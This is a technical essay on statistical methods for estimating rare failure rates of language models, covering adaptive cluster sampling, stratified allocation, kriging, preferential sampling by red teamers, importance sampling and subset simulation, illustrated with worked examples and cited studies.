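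The Hansen–Hurwitz results follow from a formula in Thompson's later work, which Hariharan, Gallucci and Heberer (2013), in *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs*, use to decide when the design is worthwhile. Let W be the share of the population's variation that lies inside networks, and let t be the total number of tests. When t is small compared with N,

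variance under the design / variance under random sampling ≈ (t/n)(1 − W).

So the design is better than random sampling when W is larger than the share of tests that are follow-ups. In the 9-cell population, W is 72%, and with a small first sample only 21% of tests are follow-ups. In the 21-cell population with counts, both figures are about 48%, so the design starts out level with random sampling. With pass/fail values, every unit in a network of failures has the value 1, so W is zero. The network's mean is also 1, so the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is the failure rate in the first sample, and the follow-up tests use up resources without changing it.

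The Horvitz–Thompson estimate can still gain from pass/fail results, because it uses the size of each network. When the first sample is large enough to hit nearly every network, the survey has counted nearly all the failures, so little uncertainty remains.

### Pass/fail results in a very large input space

No test of a language model covers an eighth of all possible prompts. When nm/N is small, the probability of hitting a network of m failures is approximately

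α ≈ nm/N.

Each network that the first sample hits therefore adds

(1/N) × m/α ≈ (1/N) × m × N/(nm) = 1/n

to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The size of the network cancels out. A larger network contains more failures, but the first sample was also likelier to hit it, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The estimate reduces to the number of networks hit divided by n, which is the hit rate of the first sample. The same cancellation occurs when inputs have unequal probabilities under the input distribution D, with the network's total probability in place of m/N.

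In a space of a billion equally likely inputs, a failure region of 10,000 has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. A first sample of 10,000 inputs has a 9.5% chance of hitting the region, which is the region's inclusion probability. After a hit, the adaptive estimate is 10.5 in 100,000, compared with 10 in 100,000 from the first sample alone. For the same first sample, the follow-up tests lower the variance by only about 5%, and each hit leads to at least 10,000 of them.

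When the survey finds and maps a region that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs, the estimated prevalence is ten times as high. It has to be that high to be right on average, because nine times out of ten the survey would miss the region and the estimate would be zero. Mapping the region shows that prevalence is at least 1 in 100,000, but gives almost no information about regions that the first sample missed.

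Each false alarm from the judge leads to unnecessary tests of neighbouring inputs. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, a first sample of 10,000 produces about ten false alarms.

Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations*, found a similar conflict between finding cases and estimating prevalence in a simulated tuberculosis survey. The population had 250,000 people in 225 areas, and 0.5% had the disease. A medical team followed a fixed route, and whenever it found an area with a high rate, it always surveyed the next one. When cases were strongly clustered, this design found up to 1.45 times as many as the standard design, but its prevalence estimate was 20–25% less efficient. That loss of efficiency nearly disappeared with larger samples. With no clustering, the estimate was as much as 60–75% less efficient.

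### Triggering on near misses

The pass/fail limit applies when the condition for follow-up is failure. A tester with a severity score can use a weaker condition, such as a score above some threshold, and still count only failures in the estimate. Near misses and failures then belong to the same network, and the first sample is much more likely to hit it.

Suppose again that a region makes up 0.1% of D, 1% of the inputs in it fail, and nothing fails elsewhere. Suppose also that every other input in the region is a near miss and the region forms a single network. A first sample of 10,000 inputs contains, on average, ten from the network but only 0.1 failures. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate multiplies the network's share of the first sample by the failure rate inside the network. If the tester knew that failure rate exactly, the relative error would be about 1/√10, or 32%, compared with 316% for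 direct sampling.

Thompson's design finds the failure rate by testing the entire network. In a space of a billion inputs, this network has a million members, and direct sampling with the same total of about 1.01 million tests would have almost the same relative error. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have a much smaller error, below 1%, because the first sample is almost certain to hit the network, but calculating it requires the network's exact size.

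Testing a random sample of the network's members would take far fewer tests. With 10,000 such tests, the tester would see about 100 failures and could estimate the internal failure rate to within about 10%. The relative error of the prevalence estimate would be 33% after 20,000 tests in total. Direct sampling would need about 900,000 tests to reach the same error.

Both options are difficult for text. If two prompts are neighbours when they differ by one word, and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a 20-word prompt has about a million neighbours. After a single hit, the design requires testing all of them before moving on to their neighbours. A program that rewrites prompts can explore a network faster, but it will reach some members more often than others, so the failure rate among its rewrites may differ from the rate in the network. It may also turn prompt A into prompt B but never B into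 A, which breaks the rule that neighbours must be mutual. Multilevel splitting, a simulation method that also uses a severity score, doesn't need a map of the network. Bayesian versions of Thompson's design use a statistical model to predict the untested part.

The gain also depends on near misses surrounding the failures. If every input near a failure looks safe, the failure forms a network of one, and the design measures such failures no better than direct sampling does.

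### Limiting the follow-up tests

Ecologists also dislike surveys of unpredictable length. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, recommend a high threshold for follow-up and small neighbourhoods, so that the final sample is not much larger than the first. Hariharan and colleagues say that a low threshold gives the best precision, and their simulated design was 1.9 times as precise as random sampling for tight clusters and 1.4 times for loose ones. However, they gave random sampling only as many tests as the adaptive design's first sample, so the comparison leaves out the follow-up tests. When those tests aren't counted, lowering the threshold never reduces precision, because it enlarges the networks.

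*Adaptive rectangular sampling* reviews several other designs that limit follow-up directly. One stops following a network at a set distance from the first hit, but its inventors could offer only a biased estimate. Another divides the area into blocks and, for each hit in a block's first sample, adds a fixed number of random tests in the same block. The block design would be easier to use with prompts, because a tester can draw more prompts from a category without defining neighbours.

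*Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy* (Salehi and Smith, 2021) also uses blocks. If the first k tests in a block include a hit, the surveyor keeps drawing random plots there until k of them are empty. On a pass/fail map of 300 plots, this was 1.11 to 2.46 times as efficient as conventional sampling in blocks. A version of Thompson's design was only 0.77 to 0.84 times as efficient with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate and 0.51 to 0.71 times with Hansen–Hurwitz. But the samples covered 9% to 45% of the map. If only one prompt in a thousand fails even in the worst category, the first ten tests there will find nothing 99% of the time, so there will be no follow-up.

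Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021, *Operation is the hardest teacher*) applied a related design to image classifiers, with the total fixed at 200 tests. With probability 80%, the next test went to an image that looked suspicious given those already tested, for example because the classifier had low confidence in its answer. Otherwise it went to a random image. The program recorded the probability of each choice and used it to correct the estimate. On 10,000 handwritten digits, 95 of which the classifier got wrong, the confidence-based version found an average of 45 errors, compared with 2 for random sampling. But its accuracy estimates were less precise than random sampling's on all five combinations of classifier and image set. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training images found only 12 errors on the same digits, but was more precise than random sampling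 on three of the five combinations. These classifiers made errors on 1% to 30% of images, so the experiments don't show how the design would perform on much rarer failures.

### Dividing tests between categories

A tester who can sort inputs into categories before testing can reduce the variance without any follow-up. Let category h have a share Wₕ of D and failure rate pₕ, and let σₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) be the standard deviation of a single pass/fail result in it. With nₕ tests in each category, the prevalence estimate Σ Wₕ × (observed failure rate in h) has variance

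Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ.

One more test in category h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². As with Koopman's rule, this reduction must be equal in all categories at the optimum, so nₕ is proportional to Wₕσₕ. This is called Neyman's rule, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Suppose a risky category makes up 1% of D and fails once in 1,000 inputs, while everything else fails once in a million. Neyman's rule puts 24% of the tests in the risky category and 76% elsewhere. With 100,000 tests, the relative error is 38%, compared with 95% for direct sampling, and the tester can expect about 24 failures in the risky category instead of one. Someone who only wanted to find failures would put every test in the risky category and expect 100. Neyman's rule puts most of the tests elsewhere because everything else makes up so much of D that even a tiny failure rate there affects the total.

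Thompson (1989), in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, combines categories with adaptive follow-up. Neyman's rule applies to the first sample, and some of the estimates replace each unit's value with the mean of its network. Networks can cross from one category into another. In a five-unit example, an estimate that discarded tests added from the other category had a variance of 39,766, about twice the 20,221 of the Horvitz–Thompson version.

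The rule requires σₕ, which the tester doesn't know. Testers commonly estimate it from a small pilot sample, but if the pilot finds no failures in a category, the estimate is zero and the rule assigns that category no further tests. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) warns that treating such noisy estimates as exact can make the final variance very large. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that in experiments with two groups, Neyman's rule with a small pilot can do worse than an equal split, particularly when outcomes include occasional extreme values. A rare failure among thousands of passes is such a value. *TS-Neyman* (2026) therefore recommends a minimum number of tests in every category.

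*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids estimates of zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot of ten tests. If all ten pass, the estimated σₕ is 0.21. In the example above, all ten would almost always pass in both categories, so the rule would use 0.21 for both, although the true values are 0.032 and 0.001. It would then divide the remaining tests in proportion to category size, which gives nearly the same result as direct sampling. When failures are rare, Neyman's rule therefore needs a better source of information about σₕ than a small pilot to be worthwhile.

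A weaker model might provide an estimate of σₕ. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model ten times on each question, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used this disagreement to decide how many of the larger model's answers to check in each group. Across four sets of questions, this method needed on average 22.9% fewer checked answers than random sampling for the same error. On one set, the mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, close to the 82.8% that the true σₕ would have given. The ideal allocation improved only slightly on random sampling there, partly because σₕ varies little when failures are common. It rises only from 0.3 to 0.5 as the failure rate goes from 10% to 50%. In the example with rare failures, σₕ differs by a factor of 30 between the categories,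 and the ideal allocation cuts the variance to less than a sixth. A smaller model could help achieve this reduction only if its own failures, or its near misses, were concentrated in the same categories.

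## Statistical models of untested inputs: kriging and biased choice of sites

Thompson's estimators use test results and inclusion probabilities, but don't predict results for individual untested inputs. Geostatistics, which began in the South African mining industry, provides methods for making such predictions. A mining engineer can use ore grades from a few drill holes to map the grade between them. A tester could map a model's severity scores in the same way, provided that nearby inputs have similar scores. The tester first has to measure how the similarity between scores changes with distance.

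### The variogram

The variogram γ(h) is half the mean squared difference between the values Y at two inputs a distance h apart:

γ(h) = ½ × mean of (Y(x) − Y(x′))², over pairs x, x′ a distance h apart.

For pass/fail results, the squared difference is 1 if the two results disagree and 0 if they agree, so γ(h) is half the share of pairs that disagree. Each of the three 6 × 6 squares in the first section has 60 pairs of cells that share a side. With the block, 10 of these pairs disagree, so γ is 0.083. With the isolated points or the diagonal strip, 20 pairs disagree and γ is 0.167. Unrelated cells would give p(1 − p), or 0.139, so only the block shows clustering in this comparison. But if the tester compares cells along the direction of the strip, no pair disagrees, so a variogram that ignores direction can miss a long thin region.

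A typical variogram rises with distance and then levels off at a distance called the range. Results further apart than the range carry no information about each other. When failure regions are similar in size, the range roughly indicates their width. The nugget is the height of the variogram just above distance zero. For a language model, it would include random variation between runs, mistakes by the judge, and the effect of any failure region narrower than the gap between tests. If the nugget makes up most of the variogram's height, nearby results predict each other poorly.

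To measure the nugget, a tester needs inputs very close together, such as small rewrites of one prompt. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work that recommends adding a few close pairs of points to an otherwise regular grid.

Pass/fail results are of little use for estimating a variogram when failures are rare, because a sample with no failures gives a variogram of zero at every distance. A severity score varies even among passes, so the tester can estimate its variogram before seeing a failure.

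### Predicting an untested input

Kriging, which takes its name from the mining engineer Danie Krige, predicts an untested value from the tested ones. Machine-learning researchers call it Gaussian-process prediction. It assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution in which the correlation between two inputs depends on the distance between them. The prediction is

overall mean + Σ wᵢ × (score of tested input i − overall mean),

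where closer inputs usually get larger weights wᵢ, and two tested inputs side by side share their weight because they carry nearly the same information.

Suppose inputs lie along a line and their severity scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20. A score of 50 or more is a failure. The correlation between two inputs' scores is 0.5 at distance 1 and halves with each further unit, and there is no nugget. The tester has tried the inputs at positions 0 and 3, which scored 80 and 20.

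The untested input at position 1 has correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 with the two tested inputs, which have a correlation of 0.125 with each other. The weights solve

w₁ + 0.125w₂ = 0.5
0.125w₁ + w₂ = 0.25,

which gives w₁ = 0.476 and w₂ = 0.190. The predicted score is 20 + 0.476 × 60 + 0.190 × 0 = 48.6. Its standard deviation is 20 × √(1 − 0.476 × 0.5 − 0.190 × 0.25) = 16.9, so the chance of a failure is 47%. The table repeats this for three other positions. The last column treats the four untested inputs as a whole population, all equally likely. The variance of their estimated average score is 87.5, and the column gives the amount by which one more test would lower it.

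| Position | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure | Cut in variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 62.4 | 14.1 | 81% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 48.6 | 16.9 | 47% | 35 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 14% | 35 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 7% | 25 |

### Where to test next

A tester who wants more failures should pick the input with the highest predicted score, which is at position −0.5. This rule tends to pick inputs close to known failures, so it may find many versions of the same failure and miss other regions.

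A tester who wants to draw the boundary of a failure region should pick the input at position 1, because its chance of failure is closest to 50%. Chipeta and colleagues treat mapping where a value exceeds a threshold as a separate goal from mapping the value itself, because a health agency may need the threshold map to decide where to act.

Picking the input with the largest standard deviation means testing position 10, far from both earlier tests. If the variogram is known, the standard deviation doesn't depend on the scores, so this rule picks the same inputs whether the earlier tests passed or failed. It spreads tests out, which is useful for making a map that is accurate everywhere. Chipeta and colleagues simulated maps of 4,096 places, of which they could test 100. Starting with 30 places and adding the most uncertain place each time gave an average prediction variance of 0.24, compared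 with 0.33 when they chose all 100 beforehand, at random but with a minimum spacing. Adding several of the most uncertain places at once works badly without a minimum distance between them, because they are often neighbours.

To estimate the average over the whole population, the best next test is at position 1 or 2, because a result at either one also improves the prediction for the other. The score at position 10 is more uncertain, but testing it improves no other prediction. In a real application, each input would be weighted by its probability under the input distribution D.

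Prevalence, however, is different from an average score. The map's estimate of prevalence is the sum of D(x) times the chance of failure at x. Much of its uncertainty comes from inputs that could easily either pass or fail, so testing near the boundary helps here too, if those inputs make up a large enough share of D. But as with Neyman's rule, a huge area with a tiny chance of failure can matter more than the boundary of a small region.

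Some rules combine these aims. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a testing system from Google DeepMind, keeps only the inputs whose predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation reaches the failure threshold, then picks the most uncertain of those. With a multiple of 1, the rule would keep positions −0.5 and 1 in the example and choose position 1.

### Sites chosen because someone expected high values

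Red teamers write prompts that they expect to make the model fail, much as prospectors drill where they expect rich ore. *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2010) calls sampling preferential when the choice of sites depends statistically on the values being mapped. Standard kriging assumes that the two are independent.

They simulated maps whose values had a standard deviation of 1.22, picked 100 sites in three ways, and used kriging to predict the value near the centre. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from 500 simulations.

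| Choice of sites | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Clustered, but unrelated to the values | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Clustered where values are high | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

Clustering the sites made predictions less precise, but biased them only when the clusters' locations depended on the values being measured. Under this preferential sampling, the estimated variogram was also much too low, because most sites had similar, high values and so differed little from each other.

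Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, found that biased choice of sites can do less damage than Diggle and colleagues saw. They used the same kind of model, in which the chance of sampling a place grows exponentially with its value. They proved that the usual variogram estimate becomes accurate as the surveyed area grows and only the overall mean stays biased, because this kind of selection shifts a normal distribution upwards without changing its spread. Diggle and colleagues simulated a stronger preference in a single small square, which probably explains their worse variograms.

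In one simulation by Lu and colleagues, the true mean and variance were both 1. Standard maximum-likelihood fitting gave estimates of 1.39 and 0.83, while their method, which also corrects the mean, gave 1.06 and 1.01. When the choice of sites depended less directly on the values, their estimate of the mean was 1.21, so the correction was partial.

A biased mean alone can badly distort an estimate of prevalence. Suppose severity scores are normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 7, so that 0.9 inputs in 100,000 reach the failure threshold of 50. If a score one standard deviation higher makes an input 2.7 times as likely to be chosen for testing, the mean among chosen inputs is 27. A map that uses this mean would estimate a failure rate of 51 in 100,000 for inputs far from any tested input, which is 56 times too high.

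The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. Diggle and colleagues reanalysed surveys of lead in moss in Galicia, Spain, from 1997 and 2000. The 1997 survey sampled more densely where its designers expected lead levels to change sharply, mostly in the more industrial north, whereas the 2000 survey used a near-regular grid. The fitted model implied that the 1997 survey had sampled more densely where there was less lead. Allowing for this raised the highest predicted concentration from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram. But the direction of the bias depended on letting the average lead level differ between the two years. With a single average, the model would have implied denser sampling where there was more lead.

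### When the analysis can ignore how the tests were chosen

Adaptive designs also test more heavily where values are high, but this need not bias a map. Chipeta and Diggle (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, give a short proof for a survey in two stages. If the first sites are chosen without regard to the unknown map, and the later ones depend only on recorded sites and results, then

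P(sites and results) = P(first sites) × P(later sites, given the first sites and results) × P(results, given the sites).

Only the last factor depends on the unknown map, so the other two don't affect which maps fit the data best. The analyst can ignore the selection rule but must include every result, passes as well as failures. The same argument applies to any number of stages.

The choice of sites can also depend on other recorded information. *Comment on* (2026), a contribution to a debate about disease mapping, recommends including the variables that influenced the choice in the statistical model. For example, if red teamers test some categories more heavily because of their risk ratings in a document, the analyst can include those ratings.

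An automated red-teaming program can meet the condition if it starts from random prompts, chooses each later prompt from its log, and keeps the whole log. Human red teamers often don't meet it, because they have information about where the model fails that isn't in the log. They may remember a trick that broke an earlier model, get a hint from someone who trained the new one, or try prompts in a private chat before submitting the ones that worked.

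If red teamers wrote down how likely they think each prompt is to succeed before running it, their ratings would capture some of this knowledge and improve a map of the prompts they tried. To estimate prevalence, however, the analyst would also need such ratings for a random sample of prompts from D, because the model has to predict failures on prompts that nobody chose to test.

Even when the selection rule can be ignored, the analysis depends on the assumed mean, variogram and normal distribution. Thompson's estimators need none of these assumptions, but they need known inclusion probabilities.

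### Prior knowledge about rare, clustered populations

A Bayesian analyst can combine Thompson's follow-up design with a prior belief that the population is rare and clustered. *Model-Based Inferences from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Rapley and Welsh, 2008) sets priors on the share of occupied cells and on how those cells group into networks. A simulation then fills in the untested part of the map many times, with each version appearing in proportion to its plausibility.

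They tested this on simulated 20 × 20 grids in which typically 5% to 20% of cells were occupied. With a first sample of 10 cells, the Bayesian estimate of the total had an average error of 45 objects and an error variance of 8,618, compared with 87 and 16,884 for Thompson's Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The Bayesian mean squared error was therefore less than half of Thompson's. The size of this gain is doubtful, though, because Thompson's estimate is unbiased over all possible samples. Its average error of 87 suggests that the simulation left some samples out, perhaps those with no hits.

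The Bayesian intervals were too narrow. Intervals of two standard deviations either side of the estimate should contain the true total about 95% of the time, but these did so only 81% of the time. Thompson's wider intervals contained it 100% of the time. The Bayesian estimates also depended heavily on the prior. When Rapley and Welsh lowered the prior mean share of occupied cells from 17% to 4%, with a first sample of 15 cells, the average underestimate rose from 30 objects to 90.

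Meeden and Qureshi use a simpler method in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach* (Statistics Canada, 2024). They put a prior only on the number of occupied cells, with a mean of about 1% of the grid. To estimate the total count, they multiply the estimated number of occupied cells by the average count in the occupied cells they have seen. On 12 test populations, with first samples of about 10% of the cells, the average absolute error was 27% to 82% smaller than for Thompson's Hansen–Hurwitz estimate. For Thompson's population of 190 objects, the average error was 46, compared with 88 for Thompson's estimate. They developed the method on six of the populations, but it also did better on the other six.

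These comparisons leave out every sample with fewer than three occupied cells, which made up 34% of the samples from one population. Meeden and Qureshi say that sensible estimates for such samples require additional prior information. If a language model fails on one in 100,000 inputs, almost every sample of 10,000 inputs would contain fewer than three failures.

### A map with no failures on it

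If no test has failed, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the tester's prior for the failure rate is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, as in both of these Bayesian methods. After n independent passes and no failures, the expected failure rate is

a / (a + b + n).

Passed tests increase only the denominator of the estimated failure rate. After 10,000 passes, Rapley and Welsh's recommended prior (a = 3, b = 15) gives an estimate of 30 failures in 100,000, Meeden and Qureshi's (a = 1, b = 90) gives 10, and a prior with a = 0.1 and b = 90 gives 1. The passes rule out high failure rates, but they can't be used to choose among these three estimates.

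Kriging has the same weakness. In the earlier example, if the input at position 0 had also scored 20, the map would predict 20 everywhere. The estimated chance of failure at position 10 would still be 7%, because it comes entirely from the assumed mean and standard deviation. When failures are far in the tail, small changes in these assumptions have large effects. With a mean of 20 and a threshold of 50, raising the standard deviation from 7 to 8 raises the expected number of failures from 0.9 to 8.8 per 100,000.

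As with Thompson's design, a severity score helps only if near misses surround the failures. If scores jump from 20 to 80 at the edge of a failure region, the map will predict a safe score inside the region.

### Gaussian processes on prompt embeddings

Huang and colleagues tested kriging on language models by measuring the distance between prompts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent text. They also built a version without embeddings, in which two questions count as similar if earlier models tended to get both right or both wrong. They estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine sets of questions after testing it on 1% of each set.

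Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the alternatives, but in their results only the version based on earlier models' scores did. That version had a smaller error than random sampling on all nine sets. The version with unmodified embeddings had a larger error than random sampling on seven of them, so prompts that are close in meaning evidently don't always fail together. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the errors were 12.8 percentage points with unmodified embeddings, 6.2 with random sampling and 1.1 with earlier models' scores.

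The embeddings were much more useful for finding failures. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 30% of the questions picked with the embedding map produced a failure, compared with 7% of random ones. On StrategyQA the figures were 48% and 17%. A map can rank inputs well enough to guide a search even if its average is wrong. The failures found with the map were more alike than those from random sampling, as expected from a search that favours inputs near known failures.

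Failure rates of 7% and 17% are far from rare, so the success of the version that uses earlier models' scores may not carry over to rare failures. That version often came within one percentage point of the true failure rate after one or two tests, so nearly all its information must have come from the earlier models. Choosing unsuitable earlier models increased the error by up to 100 times. Under the method's formulas, if every earlier model answered a question correctly, the map predicts with no uncertainty that the new model will too. No result on another question can change that prediction, and the search rule gives no reason to test the question. This version would therefore miss a failure that is new to the latest model, unless earlier models had failed on some of the same inputs.

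## Simulation studies with known answers: importance sampling and multilevel splitting

Engineers who design bridges and aircraft also need to measure very rare failures. Zuev (2015) says in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that reliability studies have considered failure probabilities from about one in a hundred to one in a billion, and that each test may be a slow computer simulation. Engineers often draw inputs in a way that produces more failures and then correct for the change, instead of mapping the untested inputs. They test these methods on simple formulas whose true failure probability they can calculate or measure with millions or billions of direct samples. These trials show how wrong an estimate can be, even when it looks precise.

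### Importance sampling

Let G(x) be the proposal distribution, which the tester samples from in place of the input distribution D(x). Multiplying and dividing by G(x) leaves the prevalence unchanged:

p = Σ D(x) q(x) = Σ G(x) × [D(x)/G(x)] × q(x).

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from G. To estimate it, the tester draws n inputs from G, runs the model on each, adds up the importance weights D(x)/G(x) of the inputs that failed, and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased as long as G gives some probability to every input that can fail.

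If a share s of the draws fail and all the failures have the same weight, the relative error is √((1 − s)/(ns)), the same as for direct sampling of a failure with prevalence s. The error is zero when s is 1, which happens if G is the input distribution restricted to the failures, so G(x) = D(x)/p for failing inputs and zero elsewhere. Every draw then fails and has weight D(x)/(D(x)/p) = p. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that a single draw from this ideal proposal gives p exactly. Nobody can use it directly, because writing it down requires knowing p and every failing input, but many methods try to approximate it.

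When a model fails on only some runs of an input, the ideal proposal becomes proportional to D(x)√q(x). Some error remains even with this proposal, because well-chosen inputs sometimes pass. If every input fails at the same tiny rate, the ideal proposal is D itself, so importance sampling has no advantage over sampling from D directly.

As a simple example, suppose each input is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model fails whenever the number is above 4.753. The prevalence is one in a million. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.753 instead, half the draws fail. The failures' weights vary somewhat, but about 540 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

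### The cross-entropy method

In that example the tester knew where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method, which Gao and Karniadakis (2025) describe in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, finds a centre by trial. The tester picks a family of proposals, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For these normal distributions, the closest member is centred on the weighted average of the failing inputs.

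At the start there are no failing inputs to average, so the method uses the worst results of each round instead.

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, which in the first round is D, and give each result a severity score.
2. Select the worst tenth, or all the failures if more than a tenth failed.
3. Refit the proposal to the selected inputs, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until the selected inputs are all failures. Then refit once more and draw a final sample for the estimate.

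In the example above, with large samples, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.95. Four rounds are enough to reach inputs that direct sampling would find once in a million draws.

The basic method uses only a tenth of each sample. Gao and Karniadakis start from an improved version that weights every input by how close it came to failing. With each round, the weights move closer to 1 for inputs that failed and 0 for those that didn't.

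### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation in 2001 to estimate how often earthquakes would damage tall buildings and bridges. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called multilevel splitting. Subset simulation doesn't require a family of proposal distributions, unlike the cross-entropy method.

Let S be the severity score and choose rising thresholds s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₘ, above which a result counts as a failure. An input can't score above one threshold without also scoring above all the lower ones, so

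p = P(S > s₁) × P(S > s₂ | S > s₁) × … × P(S > sₘ | S > sₘ₋₁).

A probability of one in a million can be written as the product of six probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate. With 1,000 samples per level, the method works as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and run them. Set s₁ halfway between the 100th and 101st highest scores, so that the first factor is 0.1.
2. Starting from each of the 100 highest-scoring inputs, propose a small random change. The rule for accepting changes favours inputs that are more likely under D. Run the changed input, move to it if it scores above s₁, and otherwise stay put. Nine such steps from each starting point add 900 inputs.
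3. Rank the 1,000 inputs, set s₂ in the same way, and continue. When the next threshold would be above the failure threshold, stop and use the share of inputs that fail as the last factor.

Each sequence of steps is a Markov chain, so the next input depends only on the current one. The acceptance rule ensures that the chains sample from D restricted to inputs above the threshold.

For a prevalence of one in a million, the first level takes 1,000 runs and the next five take 900 each, or 5,500 in total. If the chains mixed perfectly, so that all 1,000 inputs at a level were independent, each factor would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six squared errors would add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the estimate would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same relative error.

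Real chains give larger errors, because each input resembles the one before it. If the 1,000 inputs at each later level carried as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error would be 43%. Errors at different levels can also be correlated. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) derives the general error formula, which gives 57% instead of 23% in the extreme case where the errors at all six levels are perfectly correlated.

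Breitung also ran subset simulation 500 times on a problem with two failure regions. The estimates were so skewed that an interval of plus or minus two standard deviations would have been misleading. Their logarithms were close to normally distributed, so it makes more sense to calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale.

### Missing a whole failure region

Suppose that in the earlier example the model also fails on numbers below −4.753. The two failure regions are equally probable, and the prevalence is now two in a million. A tester who has found only the upper region, and centres the proposal there, will still see about 270 failures in 540 runs. The estimate will be about one in a million, half the true value, but its 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million will make it look precise.

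This estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a normal distribution centred on 4.753 will sometimes produce a number below −4.753. But that happens about once in 10²¹ draws, and the very large weight of that draw would have to make up for all the runs that missed the region. In practice, more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With direct sampling, the tester can tell from the small number of failures that there is too little information, whereas importance sampling can produce hundreds of failures and still miss half of the failure probability.

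Gao and Karniadakis tested the cross-entropy method on a problem of this kind, with two equal regions on opposite sides of the input space. Their proposals were mixtures of several components, so each could in principle cover both regions. At a true prevalence of about 8 in 100 billion, the average of 50 estimates from the existing method was 23% off, and the standard deviation of the estimates was 32% of their mean. Both figures are almost exactly what would result if 45% of the runs found only one region and the rest were right.

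They also used a function with three failure regions. The table compares the existing method, using three mixture components, with their version, which searches more widely. Each row summarises 50 estimates.

| Failures per 100,000 inputs | Existing method: error of the average | Existing method: spread | New method: error of the average | New method: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 | 2% | 61% | 0.3% | 5% |
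| 65 | 15% | 32% | 1% | 6% |
| 9 | 23% | 18% | 4% | 10% |
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

As failures became rarer, the existing method's estimates agreed more closely with each other but moved further from the truth. Gao and Karniadakis say the method failed to find the third region. In the last row, one of the three regions contains about 24% of the failure probability, so nearly all runs probably missed that region. A tester who repeated the method several times and saw a spread of only 7% would have had good reason to trust it. Using six components instead of three increased the error to 31%.

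The true values in these comparisons are themselves estimates from 100 million direct samples. In the last row, those samples would contain only about 1,000 failures, which gives the true value a relative error of about 3%, so the new method's 8% is only a rough figure.

A narrow proposal can also miss most of a single region. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, tested methods on a problem with one flat failure boundary, a failure prevalence of 23 in 100,000, and up to 100 dimensions. One competing method, which moves a single proposal of fixed width towards the failures, gave an average estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻¹² in 80 dimensions. This was about 40 million times too low, yet the reported spread was only 50%.

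### When the severity score misleads

The cross-entropy method and subset simulation assume that high-scoring inputs lead towards failures. Like Thompson's design and kriging, they can therefore miss failures that have no near misses around them.

Suppose the prevalence is one in a million, with half the failures surrounded by near misses and the other half isolated among inputs with ordinary scores. The first 1,000 draws have a 0.05% chance of including an isolated failure. Later levels search around the highest-scoring inputs, so they can reach an isolated failure only by chance. Multilevel splitting will therefore usually find only the failures surrounded by near misses and estimate the prevalence at one in two million. If all the failures were isolated, it would follow rising scores to inputs that never fail. The method also can't work with pass/fail verdicts alone, because they give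 it no way to rank a sample of passes.

Near misses can also lead the search to the wrong failures. In one of Breitung's examples, an input is a pair of standard normal numbers, and the system fails if the first is above 4 or the second is above 5. The first kind of failure has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 and the second 0.03 in 100,000. The severity score rises slowly with the first number until that number reaches 3.5, and quickly with the second until that number reaches 2. As a result, among the 1% of inputs with the highest severity scores, only about one in a hundred lies in the direction of the first kind of failure, although that kind makes up 99% of all failures.

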